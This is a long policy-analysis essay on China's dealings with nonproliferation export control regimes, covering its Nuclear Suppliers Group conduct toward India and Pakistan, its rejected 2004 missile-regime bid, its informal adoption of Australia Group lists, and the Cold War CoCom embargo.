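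Biswal's description was an exaggeration. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani commentary in The News International, says Switzerland and Austria were also unwilling to give way in 2016. Hibbs had written in 2011 that more governments were prepared to resist Indian membership than had resisted the exemption. The group's existing criteria supported these governments. According to the commentary, a candidate should belong to the NPT or to a nuclear-weapon-free zone and accept comprehensive safeguards, and India did neither.

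Still, India's supporters evidently thought that China was the government to persuade. Udayavani reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister said Russia was talking to China about India's bid. Geng went too far when he responded that all the members supported the two-step approach. They had agreed to discuss the general question, which did not commit them to settling it before they considered India.

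### Treaty principle or protection of Pakistan

Indian critics suspect that China's membership test is meant to protect Pakistan. Udayavani's *No change in stand on India's entry into NSG* reports that Beijing backed Pakistan's application. But there is also some evidence that China's objection is principled. China spoke of non-discrimination in 2008, when the policy under discussion favoured India, and Pakistan had not yet applied for anything. Other governments with no stake in Pakistan shared China's concern for the treaty, and Goldschmidt had called for common criteria long before China did.

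China's own reactor sales count heavily against that explanation, though. China stretched the grandfather clause to sell reactors to Pakistan, a state outside the NPT, which a government that put the treaty's authority first would hardly have done. It also made those sales without waiting for the group to settle a common rule, although it insisted on such a rule before the group admitted India.

The wording of the 2019 statement also fits the critics' account, though an off-the-cuff remark in translation is weak evidence. The spokesman said the plan would have to be "acceptable to all NPT non-parties". Taken literally, that would give Pakistan a say over the terms of India's admission, although Pakistan is not a member of the group. Pakistan could then reject any criterion that India met and it did not, such as a clean export record, which would be hard for Pakistan to show after its scientist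 A. Q. Khan smuggled nuclear technology.

If the members agreed on a standard that India met and Pakistan did not, China would have to choose between its stated principle and its ally, and its choice would show which matters more to it. The members have never agreed on such a standard. On the available evidence, concern for Pakistan explains more of China's conduct than concern for the treaty does. It accounts for the reactor sales and helps explain why China accepted India's 2008 exemption but not its membership. The exemption created a precedent that Pakistan could invoke, while membership would let India keep Pakistan out permanently. China may also not want to give a rival a say in the rules.

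India's application has not advanced since. The 2022 and 2023 plenaries ended without a conclusion on either candidate (Batool, 2023, *Player or pawn*). The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), from South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, does not mention India, and neither does the chair's address to the NPT conference in May 2026. India was still outside the group on 15 June 2026, ten years after it applied, when Slovakia restated its support for the bid during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi (The Tribune, *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*).

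### The rules China kept

After joining, China amended its two sets of nuclear export regulations to require full-scope safeguards, as it had promised, and added a catch-all provision, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010). Pakistan does not meet the safeguards condition, so China's later reactor sales to Pakistan comply with its own regulations and the group's guidelines only if the grandfather argument holds.

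CLAWS, which is otherwise harshly critical of China's record, describes further changes that the State Council announced in December 2006. The revised rules set specific penalties for exporters who broke them and barred buyers of Chinese enrichment technology from using it to enrich uranium above 20 percent, well below the level normally used in weapons. They also let the government suspend exports to a recipient if there was a danger of nuclear terrorism.

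In a 2021 white paper published in China Daily, China says that it updates its control lists in step with the NSG's and takes part in drafting lists and sharing information. It also says that it hosted three training courses between 2015 and 2019 for Asia-Pacific officials who carry out the UN Security Council's resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. There is no independent measure of how much China contributes in the NSG's meetings.

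There is better evidence that China has not obstructed them. The NSG changed its control lists after its plenaries in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the members also endorsed a five-year review of enrichment technology, which concluded that the existing restrictions needed no change. Each of these decisions required China's consent. In technical work, at least, there is little sign of the stalling Lantos feared, even in years when China's relations with Washington were poor.

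### How much membership restrained China

China would probably have sold Pakistan the same reactors from outside the group, with the same inspections at the plants. As a member, it had to find a legal argument for the sales and face questions at two successive plenaries. The prospect of more questions may be one reason the Karachi deal began in secret, but none of this stopped a sale. Membership might have restrained China more if it prevented deals with other customers, but there were few candidates. After 2008 the rule no longer blocked even civil sales to India.

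The veto made a clearer difference, because from outside the group China could have objected to India's application but not stopped it. As a member, it could withhold its consent, and it did not have to do so alone because other members also had doubts. China has used the veto narrowly, to keep India waiting, and has let changes to the control lists through. It also needed no new rule to resist India's application, since the group's published criteria already favoured parties to the NPT, which India has not joined.

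American officials were therefore right about how China would behave in the group's ordinary work. They were wrong to expect that several dozen governments would press China over Pakistan more effectively than Washington could alone. Ten governments pressed China in 2010, but it still built the reactors there.

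## China's failed application to the Missile Technology Control Regime

In October 2004, little more than four months after China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime did not agree to admit it. China had prepared both applications in much the same way, by writing each group's control list into Chinese law and then sending its chairman a letter. But China had few nuclear customers left to give up apart from Pakistan, while its missile firms still had several customers. American officials also believed that some of those firms were supplying Iran during the membership talks.

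### The 500-kilogram threshold

The regime's founders set its threshold at a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range to cover missiles able to deliver a nuclear weapon but not smaller rockets. Anthony and Bauer write in *Transfer controls*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2005 yearbook, that those figures matched the missiles likely to deliver a first-generation nuclear weapon.

Category I covers missiles and drones above the range and payload threshold, their major subsystems, and the factories that make them. Members should almost never export these. Category II covers less sensitive parts, dual-use goods, and missiles that reach 300 kilometres with a smaller payload. Members consider these exports case by case, and should normally refuse if they judge that the buyer wants the item to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control,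 Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) sets out both categories, and most of its complaints about China depend on the difference between them.

The threshold leaves room for argument because a missile flies farther with a lighter load. A manufacturer can therefore advertise a range just below the limit for a missile that would exceed it after a small adjustment.

The G7 countries negotiated the Missile Technology Control Regime between 1983 and 1987 without China. In *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, Victor Zaborsky, an export control specialist at the University of Georgia, writes that they regarded China, which had intercontinental missiles, as one of the countries that should not get their technology. But China was also becoming a supplier. In the late 1980s it sold medium-range DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia, after the United States had refused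 to sell the Saudis something similar. By the early 1990s the United States was trying both to keep missile technology from reaching China and to stop China from exporting it.

In *The Hague Code of Conduct and China*, Bondaz, Liu and Maitre (2021) explain that China's missile industry developed missiles the Chinese army had not asked for and had to find foreign buyers to keep its factories going. The big missile companies also had the same rank in the state hierarchy as the Foreign Ministry, whose diplomats were making the promises.

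### Sanctions and pledges

In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese state companies for selling Pakistan equipment for the M-11, a short-range missile. According to Zaborsky, Washington also suspected a plan to sell Syria technology for the longer-range M-9. To have the sanctions lifted, China promised Secretary of State James Baker in writing in March 1992 that it would abide by the regime's original "guidelines and parameters". The American government announced that this promise covered both missiles.

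That December, reports surfaced that China had delivered 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan and built it a missile factory near Rawalpindi. China argued that the M-11 fell outside the regime's limits because it could carry 500 kilograms only 280 kilometres. American experts replied that a small change in the payload would extend its range to the 300-kilometre limit. The United States imposed new sanctions in 1993, this time on China's Ministry of Aerospace Industry, and China threatened to withdraw its promise.

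The two governments settled the dispute in October 1994. China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, which meant that missiles would now be judged by their actual capability rather than their advertised range. Zaborsky reads this as ruling out further sales of the M-11. In the same statement, both governments said they would promote China's eventual membership of the regime.

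The 1994 promise covered only complete missiles. In October 1996 China stated that it had never promised anything about the parts and materials on the regime's control list, and Chinese firms kept supplying missile-related goods to Iran and Pakistan. In June 1998 China reaffirmed a policy of preventing exports that could help India or Pakistan build ballistic missiles for nuclear weapons. In November 2000 it extended this policy to every country and agreed to publish export controls. In return, Washington waived the sanctions that American law required for earlier transfers to Iran and Pakistan. The State Department complained that the 2000 pledge did not mention Category II missiles. The pledge also did not cover cruise missiles.

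The State Department's report describes these years as a cycle. American intelligence would detect a transfer, and China would deny it or say that its promises did not cover it. After long talks, China would make a new promise and Washington would waive the sanctions. This description is fair, but it omits that the promises grew wider and the trade changed. China had stopped selling complete ballistic missile systems by the mid-1990s, according to *Chinese Missile Technology Control* (Rasmussen 2007), and in 1997 it refused a Saudi request for replacements. Its firms still sold components, production equipment and technical help. Such sales are harder to detect, and they helped Pakistan make its own missiles.

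China also objected to the regime on principle. Rasmussen reports that China asked why the regime restricted missiles but not combat aircraft, which can also deliver nuclear weapons. The United States was a leading exporter of combat aircraft, and Taiwan was one of its customers. Chinese officials linked restraint on missiles to American arms sales to Taiwan and to American missile defence. President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in September 1992, and the reports of complete M-11s in Pakistan followed within months. The timing does not prove that China was retaliating, since it was already selling Pakistan M-11 equipment in 1991.

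China also resented American missile defence plans. Rasmussen writes that the United States planned to have more interceptors by the end of 2009 than China had long-range missiles on land and at sea combined. From Beijing's point of view, Washington was asking China to limit its missile exports while building a system that could neutralise China's own missiles. That helps explain why China treated restraint as something to exchange for American concessions, though it does not excuse breaking a promise.

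In August 2002 China published regulations on missile exports with a control list that Anupam Srivastava (2005) calls virtually identical to the regime's. The regulations also barred exporters from selling an unlisted item if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would use it for weapons of mass destruction. This closed most of the gap between China's written rules and the regime's. But Srivastava found that officials took a very narrow view of the military uses of dual-use goods when they considered licences, especially for buyers in Iran. The State Department complained that China had no system for checking that goods stayed with the approved buyer.

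### The bid of 2004

In September 2003 Foreign Minister Li Zhaoxing wrote to the regime's chairman that China was "ready to positively consider membership". Anthony and Bauer say the members took this as an application. Srivastava dates the application to July 2004, when a Chinese vice foreign minister told a conference that "we are willing to sign up". Zaborsky, writing just before the October plenary, thought China had not yet formally applied. The uncertainty made little practical difference, because the members discussed the bid anyway.

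Diplomats and experts from 15 member states met a Chinese delegation in Paris in February 2004. They reviewed China's regulations and agreed that these were consistent with international standards. A second meeting, in Beijing in June, dealt with enforcement, which was much harder to settle. Anthony and Bauer attribute the difficulty to the fact that Chinese enterprises were still working on missile programmes in Iran and elsewhere. Some members wanted to know how Chinese officials could be applying the regime's guidelines and still license such exports.

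Zaborsky thought that China wanted membership largely to help its space industry. A 1995 agreement had allowed China to launch 15 American-built satellites up to 2001. After the November 2000 pledge, the State Department offered to discuss a new quota, but it dropped the idea when it imposed new sanctions in September 2001. In March 1998, Clinton's National Security Council had considered a larger bargain, under which China would receive more space cooperation, a blanket waiver for satellite launches and membership of the regime in return for effective controls on its missile exports.

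By 2004 the United States was not offering China anything comparable, and membership alone would not have restored the launches. Brazil had joined the regime hoping to obtain space technology, but the United States then pressed it to curb its rocket programme.

In the weeks before the plenary, the United States imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies. It accused one, Xinshidai, of spreading missile technology and barred its goods from the United States for two years. It penalised the other seven for unspecified deals with Iran. American intelligence officials told the press that Chinese missile technology had gone to Iran earlier that year, while China was negotiating its entry. A Chinese spokesman called the sanctions "wrong practices" and said China's opposition to proliferation was firm and rigorous.

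The regime's 34 members met in Seoul from 6 to 8 October and issued a statement that did not mention China's bid. A week later, a US official said the members had not reached a consensus because of concerns that China would not live up to the regime's standards, according to Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004). "They're not there yet," the official said. Ten other candidates also failed, including Romania and Slovenia, neither of which had been accused of selling missiles to Iran. The regime was hard for any country to join by then, so China's rejection was less exceptional than it may have seemed to the Chinese government.

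At the next plenary, in Madrid in September 2005, the members decided not to consider China's application. American and British officials told Srivastava that Russia and the United Kingdom were more willing than the United States to acknowledge Chinese progress, but that every member thought China had to block more exports. Those officials had an interest in describing the refusal as unanimous, but their account suggests that the United States was not simply overruling other members that wanted to admit China. The press release after the 2006 plenary in Copenhagen did not mention China, and Washington still opposed the application.

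### Whether to let China in

The American case against admitting China rested on Chinese companies that kept exporting after they had been caught. Zaborsky reported in SpaceNews after the Madrid meeting that the State Department had sanctioned foreign companies 115 times from January 2001 to April 2005, and that 80 of those sanctions were against Chinese firms. US officials called some of these firms "serial proliferators", including the arms manufacturer NORINCO and the rocket company Great Wall Industry. After another round of sanctions in December 2004, NORINCO offered to set up an internal compliance programme if Washington lifted the sanctions, but Washington refused. Srivastava took the offer as a sign that the company still saw compliance as a bargaining chip.

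It was unclear whether the Chinese government was unable or unwilling to control these firms. The licensing office in the Ministry of Commerce had only seven employees to handle all dual-use exports relevant to weapons of mass destruction, and many border posts lacked equipment to detect controlled goods. But Zaborsky also suspected that China's leaders had decided that good relations with Iran and Pakistan were worth the American sanctions, a problem that more staff and better equipment would not have solved.

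The number of sanctions probably overstates how often Chinese firms broke the regime's rules. As Rasmussen notes, American law allowed the government to punish exports to Iran that fell below the thresholds of the multilateral control lists. A Chinese company could therefore be sanctioned for selling something the regime did not require its own members to control. The number also depends on how actively Washington looked for sales to punish, and the Bush administration made a strong effort to find them.

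American officials also worried about China's own missiles. In June 2005 China tested the JL-2, a submarine-launched missile that would be able to reach parts of the United States from waters near the Chinese coast. If membership made it easier for China to obtain rocket technology for its space programme, some of that technology might end up in such missiles. This was a weak reason to keep China out, because membership gives no right to technology and the United States could have kept refusing export licences. Sharing information was a more serious risk, since some of the suspicious buyers that members discussed were Chinese customers.

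Zaborsky still wanted to admit China. He argued that the regime gained little from candidates such as Malta and Cyprus, which exported no missiles, and should concentrate on countries that did. He expected membership to support China's reforms and make them harder to reverse, and exclusion to encourage China to keep selling. He also thought that existing sanctions had little effect because most of the sanctioned firms did no business with Americans, and that joint space projects would give those firms something to lose. In late 2005 he added that, after sixteen months of Chinese membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the other members did not regret admitting China. Rasmussen similarly wrote in 2007 that refusing China because its controls were inadequate was less helpful than working to improve them.

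But Zaborsky himself expected China to interpret the regime's rules as narrowly as possible if they threatened profitable deals. China had done this with the M-11, and later did so again in the Nuclear Suppliers Group when it sold more reactors to Pakistan. Russia's record also counts against the idea that membership locks in reform. Russia joined the missile regime in 1995, yet the State Department's 2005 report found that Russian entities were still supplying missile technology to programmes in Iran, India and China.

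Russia's record is also a problem for the opponents of admission, since it shows that members tolerated from one another some of the conduct for which they kept China out. I think admission would probably not have ended Chinese help to Pakistan's missile programme, because China had strategic reasons for it that membership would not have changed. Exclusion did not end it either. The members also gave China little idea of what it would have to do to be admitted. In the 1990s, American negotiators had asked for specific nuclear export rules and offered reactors in return. In the missile talks, China had already written the rules, and the remaining demand was that it enforce them better.

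### Whether rejection changed China's behaviour

Bondaz and colleagues say the failed bid made Chinese experts more cynical about the regime. In 2012 Ren Yuanzhe, of China Foreign Affairs University, wrote that the regime mainly served the interests of Western developed countries, especially the United States. In 2016 a scholar at Beijing Normal University questioned its legitimacy and called for changes to its structure.

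The same study contains evidence against explaining Chinese cynicism simply as resentment at the rejection. Between 2006 and 2013, after the rejection, many Chinese academics argued for stronger export controls at home, partly to win international acceptance. Two of them recommended the European Union's dual-use trade rules as a model. The cynicism also predated the rejection, since China had long criticised the supplier regimes as cartels that protected Western countries' technological lead. Bondaz and colleagues also find much the same cynicism about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where rejection cannot explain it because China was allowed to join.

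China's exports changed less than its rhetoric. Bondaz and colleagues list seven Chinese missiles offered for export that became publicly known between 2004 and 2012. All of them fall below the Category I threshold, some only just. The BP-12A, which Qatar paraded in December 2017, carries 480 kilograms for 280 kilometres. The SY-400 flies 400 kilometres but carries only 200 kilograms. The designers seem to have been working to the regime's limit years after China's application failed.

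The trade in parts and equipment also continued. In 2011 a Chinese state company exported heavy vehicles to North Korea as "off-road trucks", and North Korea used them to carry intercontinental missiles. The network of a Chinese businessman known as Karl Lee supplied missile components to Iran. Such trade took place before, during and after China's bid, so the rejection did not start it.

The clearest change came in China's votes on the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement from 2002 that is open to every country. Its subscribers promise restraint in developing and spreading ballistic missiles, publish yearly declarations about their missile policies, and notify one another before launches. China took part in discussions of the draft but did not join, saying that the drafters had not resolved some of its concerns. It still voted for the UN General Assembly resolutions supporting the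 Code in 2004, 2005 and 2008, but abstained on all six between 2010 and 2020. In 2020, 176 countries voted in favour and only ten abstained, including China, Pakistan and Syria.

This change came too late to be a direct reaction to the rejection. On 26 October 2004, less than three weeks after the Seoul plenary, the Chinese delegation at the United Nations said that China agreed with the Code's nonproliferation objective. China supported that year's resolution and the next two. It began abstaining only in 2010, and Chinese leaders have never explained why.

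China's growing missile force is a better explanation. Subscribers to the Code must report how many ballistic missiles they launched in the past year, and American officials estimated that China tested up to 100 in 2019 and 220 in 2020. Bondaz and colleagues found a general feeling in China that advance notice would help foreign governments gather intelligence on these tests. They also report a worry that the Code might gradually merge with the missile regime and restrict China's transfers of missile technology. The rejection may have added to that worry, because China would have less reason to fear the regime's influence if it had a vote there.

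China did not object to all launch notifications. In 2010, the year of its first abstention, it brought into force an agreement with Russia that requires each country to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of some missile launches. The agreement applies only to missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres fired in the other country's direction, and it allows exceptions in special cases. China was willing to accept limited obligations to a partner it had chosen, but not the Code's wider obligations to well over a hundred states.

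China also kept in touch with the regime that had rejected it. Fu Cong, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, met the regime's chair, Dell Higgie of New Zealand, in October 2019. In December 2020, Chinese participants attended an EU-funded online seminar on the Hague Code. These contacts do not show that China still expected to join, and by 2024 the ministry had stopped mentioning the application in its account of the regimes.

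On this evidence, the rejection mostly coincided with the cooling rather than causing it. It confirmed a suspicion of Western clubs that many Chinese officials and scholars already held, and it probably weakened the argument at home that better controls would earn acceptance. But China was reluctant to be open about its missiles before it applied, and its dealings with Iran and Pakistan continued throughout. The rejection most plausibly affected China's interest in joining, although the regime admitted almost nobody for the next two decades, which also gave China little reason to try again.

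### India's veto and the position in 2026

India's admission to the regime in 2016 made China's entry even less likely. India can now block China's application, just as China has helped keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In theory, each could agree to admit the other, but China would have to let India into the nuclear group without Pakistan, and India could not promise that the United States or any other member that still distrusted China would agree to admit it.

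The missile regime remains active, and in 2025 its experts kept up informal contacts with those of the Wassenaar Arrangement on their control lists. But since its arms control white paper of September 2005, China has instead advocated a non-discriminatory mechanism on missiles that all countries could accept. Russia, although a member of the regime, made a related appeal when it hosted the 2021 plenary in Sochi. According to NTI, its deputy foreign minister pointed to the lack of binding international agreements on missiles and called for an inclusive dialogue.

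China also remains outside the Hague Code (Eurasia Review, *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests*, 2026), which has 145 participants (Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, *joint statement on notifications of ballistic missile launches*). In July 2026 China fired a strategic missile from a submarine into the South Pacific after giving Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea only several hours' notice. The following month 41 countries, including the United States, called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, rejected their statement and said that geopolitical calculations should not "hijack" China's goodwill in giving any notice (Gokce, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*, 2026). China had already promised Russia the same 24 hours' notice in an agreement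 the two countries renewed in 2020 for another ten years.

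## Following control lists without membership

In August 2002, China issued missile export rules that nearly copied the control list of a regime it had not joined, and which later declined to admit it. Many governments follow a club's list without belonging to the club, but their commitment varies widely.

### Forms of adherence

In 2014, the missile regime and the Australia Group both set up formal procedures for governments to follow their control lists without becoming members. To become a recognised adherent of the missile regime, a government writes to the French foreign ministry, the regime's point of contact. It promises to control everything on the list according to the guidelines and, as SIPRI explains, to adopt any later changes. The members do not vote on this declaration. All four recognised adherents have made one, most recently Cyprus.

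The Australia Group's members likewise neither approve a government's declaration nor check whether the government keeps to it, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025). Kazakhstan was the group's only adherent for ten years, until Albania and Montenegro made declarations in 2025.

Israel made its promise to the United States rather than to the missile regime. Spector (2018) reports in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* that, in return, Israel is exempt from possible sanctions under the US Arms Export Control Act. The regime itself can't offer a benefit as valuable as this exemption.

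China has made several promises to Washington about missiles, but it has never sent the Missile Technology Control Regime the declaration that would make it a recognised adherent. Its own accounts are cautiously worded. In *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that China "borrowed" the regime's guidelines and control list when it drafted its regulations. The 2021 white paper in China Daily uses "referred to" instead. Both verbs describe something Chinese officials did once, without committing China to follow later changes.

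The control lists keep changing. China's written promise of 1992 covered the regime's original guidelines. In 1992 and 1993 the members extended their rules to missiles meant for chemical or biological warheads, and began to require a licence for any missile with a range of 300 kilometres or more, whatever its payload. Today a recognised adherent would have to adopt a change like that, but China can decide for itself whether to do so.

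Other governments adopt the lists without making any commitment to follow them. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged every state to have export controls, and copying a list is easier than writing one. Brockmann mentions the Philippines and Singapore as states that use the Australia Group's lists but have not declared adherence. A copied list is therefore weak evidence of what a government thinks of the club that wrote it.

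### China's quarrel with the Australia Group

The Australia Group began work in 1985, while governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Non-aligned states argued that the convention's article on economic and technical development would rule out barriers to the chemical trade. They made a similar argument under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers access to technology for peaceful purposes.

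China opposed the group "vehemently" until the late 1990s, according to NTI's *China Biological Overview*. In 2001 China, Iran, Cuba and Pakistan objected to a draft protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it promoted discriminatory export controls. A Chinese defence white paper had called for a verification mechanism only a year earlier.

The group's members replied that export controls help governments keep their treaty promise not to assist anyone in acquiring such weapons. This is a good answer to the charge that the controls violate the treaties, but it doesn't address the complaint about who decides. A country can belong to both treaties and comply with them, yet still have its purchases restricted by a club in which it has no vote.

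China objected more to the group's authority than to the contents of its lists, much of which it was adopting at the same time. It issued its first chemical export rules as part of preparing to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in June 1998 it added ten dual-use chemicals. The Arms Control Association's *China Issues Chem-Bio Export Control Laws* notes that China issued biological and chemical export regulations four days apart in October 2002, while senior Chinese and American officials were meeting. The chemical regulations extended licensing to more chemicals and to production equipment.

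Washington had been urging China to tighten these controls since at least 1997, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright reported troubling sales of dual-use goods to Iran. According to NTI, China began consultations with the Australia Group only in March 2004. China adopted the group's rules while bargaining with the United States rather than with the group, as it had with the nuclear list in 1998.

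In its *Statement on National Implementation Measures* (2003), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 79 pathogens, 17 toxins and seven categories of equipment on the country's biological control list, and claimed that these covered almost all sensitive biological items. In July 2006 China added fourteen more items, including the SARS coronavirus. NTI goes further than the ministry, writing that the Chinese controls "fully mirror" the group's lists.

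The rules around the list were also familiar. An exporter needed a licence and had to submit a certificate stating who would use the goods and for what. The buyer had to promise not to use them for biological weapons and not to pass them on without the Chinese government's consent.

China's catch-all rule was at first narrower than the supplier regimes' version, which applies if the buyer may intend an unlisted item for a weapons programme. Under the 2002 biological regulations, a Chinese exporter had to refuse to export an item if it knew or should have known that the buyer would use it "directly" for biological weapons. A firm that only suspected this, or whose goods would have helped a weapons programme indirectly, could have argued that the rule did not apply. China has since moved closer to the regimes' wording. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, requires a licence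 for unlisted items that may be used for weapons of mass destruction, and China repealed the 2002 regulations in December 2024.

### Fermenters on the two lists

One item, the fermenter, shows that "fully mirror" is too strong. Fermenters are vessels for growing microorganisms. Vaccine makers need them, and so would anyone producing anthrax in quantity.

The Australia Group controls fermenters with a total internal volume of 20 litres or more that can grow microorganisms, or live cells for producing viruses or toxins, without releasing aerosols. It also controls some of their components, such as growth chambers designed to be sterilised in place.

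In the *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Export Control* (2002), China's State Council divided the biological list into two parts. Officials had 15 working days to decide on an application for items in Part I and 45 for items in Part II, which included the agents of anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Part I included fermenters of less than 100 litres, "with special emphasis on aggregate orders or designs for use in combined systems".

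A ten-litre fermenter is too small for the Australia Group's entry, but the 2002 Chinese wording covered it, so the Chinese list was stricter in this respect. A 50-litre fermenter falls under both entries. If it meets the aerosol test, an Australia Group member must require a licence for it whether the customer wants one vessel or twenty. Under the Chinese entry, officials were to focus on bulk orders and linked systems, and they had a third of the time they had for Part II items. Someone buying a single stand-alone vessel might therefore have attracted less scrutiny in China. The Chinese entry for small fermenters also left out components.

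The 100-litre threshold probably came from the group itself, which used it before lowering the limit to 20 litres. The group later revised its fermenter controls again, and the United States put the new version into force in December 2016, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security (2016). The Chinese list also relied on the 1993 edition of a World Health Organization manual to define a high-security laboratory, while the group now uses the 2004 edition. The 1993 edition was still cited when China Daily republished the *Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Biological Agents and Related Equipment* (2015).

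China may have changed the fermenter entry since 2002, so this comparison is better evidence of how a copied list becomes outdated than of what a Chinese exporter must do today. Members' lists also lag behind the group's. A US rule in the Federal Register (2024) applied changes that the group had agreed in 2023 and 2024. Unlike China, however, members have committed to adopting the group's changes.

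In December 2024 China merged its dual-use lists into one. The new list sorts items by industry and then by type, much like the European Union's list, which combines the lists of all the regimes. The similar layout makes the two easier to compare, but the thresholds may still differ, because merging old entries does not update them. The Australia Group also changed its lists again in June 2026.

### What adherence gives and what it lacks

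China has never had an exemption from sanctions like Israel's. It has obtained some relief by promising to follow the missile guidelines, but only through one-off bargains with Washington, and these did not protect it from new sanctions. Spector records American sanctions on Chinese firms as late as September 2017, for supporting North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes.

Adherence may also help trade. Brockmann cites a growing body of research suggesting that states that adopted comprehensive controls became more trusted partners in advanced technology, because suppliers worry less that goods will be diverted. China is less likely than Singapore to benefit, because American officials also worry about what China itself would do with the technology.

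The clubs themselves offer modest benefits. The missile regime held four technical meetings for outsiders between 2009 and 2018 to explain changes to its list. Recognised adherents may suggest changes, meet the regime's chair and see some enforcement presentations if members agree to share them. But the regime also briefs applicants and other interested states on list changes, so China could expect to learn little more by sending in the declaration.

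SIPRI suggests that few states use the formal adherence procedure because it looks like "second class membership" and because they fear never becoming full members. The Australia Group has made clear that adherence does not lead automatically to membership. A country that had asked for full membership and been put off would, by formally adhering, have publicly accepted a lesser status.

Informal adherence also leaves China more freedom. Members decide on their own licences too, but the Australia Group requires them to have a system for notifying one another of refusals, and they have agreed not to undercut each other. China receives no such notices from the group. Its officials could unknowingly approve a sale that a member had just refused, and would not have to explain the decision at the next plenary. Adherence does not require political loyalty either. Kazakhstan voted for all three of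 the UN resolutions in which China criticised export control clubs.

An adherent's most serious disadvantage is that it does not get the intelligence that members share. Members of the missile regime exchange details of refused exports and procurement attempts, along with working papers, through a protected database, and their meetings sometimes include highly classified material. Lacking this information makes it harder for a government to catch smugglers. *Bridging the gap* (Huang 2012), a study of Chinese export controls published by the British government, found that Chinese agencies tended to investigate only after the United States, Britain or the European Union had given them information. Excluding China from the exchange protects the members' secrets, but it also makes it harder for China to enforce the rules they want it to enforce.

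### From the list to the shipment

Huang compared China's regulations with the standards of the missile regime, the Australia Group and Wassenaar, and found that the written rules contained all the usual elements, including licences, control lists, end-user certificates, catch-all clauses and penalties. China's missile rules were in some respects stricter than the missile regime's guidelines. The main gap was in the kind of dual-use technology that Wassenaar covers.

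The study is less conclusive on chemicals, because it relies on Chinese officials' reports that China's controls were in line with the Australia Group's lists. Huang also complained that nobody had made a comprehensive, up-to-date comparison. One reason was that many of the Chinese texts had no full English translation.

Enforcement was much weaker. By 2012 the Chinese government had publicly punished only four or five violations of its export controls. Inspectors faced a large industry, as China had declared 1,855 chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, about a third of the world total. NTI describes the enforcement effort as understaffed and underfunded.

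A matching list shows that a government has the legal power to stop a sale and to punish a firm that ships without a licence. It also gives other governments something specific to complain about, which Washington lacked in 1996 because the ring magnets sold to Pakistan weren't on any list. But a government could copy every entry and then approve every application. China has published little about how many licences it refuses, how often customs officers stop unlicensed goods, or what happens to the firms they catch, so it is hard to judge what it actually exports.

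Harmful exports do not prove that a government adopted its control list insincerely, either. The Australia Group was created because a UN investigation found that Iraq had obtained materials for chemical weapons from several Western states. Firms in member countries have evaded good rules, and some of the Chinese cases may also be evasion by firms.

According to Spector, American officials have tended to say that Beijing cannot police so much trade, and they hesitate to accuse it of deliberately helping foreign missile programmes. Spector was not fully persuaded, because the leaks to Iran and North Korea had lasted so many years. Huang's findings also suggest that capacity was only part of the problem. Chinese officials appeared unwilling to investigate large, influential state-owned companies, and a shortage of inspectors does not explain that, because these are the easiest exporters for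 a government to find.

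## China and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The main gap Huang found in China's written export rules was in the advanced dual-use technology that the Wassenaar Arrangement covers. China has also kept more distance from Wassenaar than from the missile regime, which it at least tried to join. This is partly because Wassenaar replaced CoCom, the Western committee that embargoed the communist states during the Cold War. For several years, CoCom's members treated China more harshly than the Soviet Union.

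### CoCom's list for China

The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949. In 1952, while Chinese and American troops were fighting in Korea, they added a China Committee to restrict trade with China and North Korea. After CoCom relaxed its Soviet controls in 1954, the China Committee still controlled around 200 items that members could sell to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, according to *Beyond the Arms Embargo*, a study of European technology sales to China. This gap was called the "China differential". It went well beyond weapons, since the China Committee's *International China Embargo List* (1953) has headings for metals, petroleum products, rubber and electronics.

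The United States banned all its own trade with China and tried to persuade its allies to restrict theirs as tightly as possible. Britain, Japan, France and West Germany pressed for looser rules, largely because their firms wanted the business. A US government paper released by the CIA records that these four, along with Norway, Denmark and Portugal, also objected on principle to treating China differently from the Soviet bloc. According to the CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations*, Britain at one point indicated that it would drop the extra controls on China alone if the United States did not support a substantial relaxation, though American officials were not sure it would go that far. The extra controls ended in 1957. That June, a British minister told Parliament that Britain would license for China everything it did not restrict for the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957).

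A smaller differential returned in the late 1960s, according to Gong's *Computers for China* (2025), a history based on archives in five countries. To hinder China's nuclear testing, CoCom's members stopped licensing 42 items for China while simplifying their licensing for the Soviet Union. Members argued most about computers. In October 1968 the American delegation said that no computer on CoCom's list should go to China, because it might improve Chinese warheads and missiles. Japan and Britain, whose young computer industries were looking for customers, resisted tighter controls.

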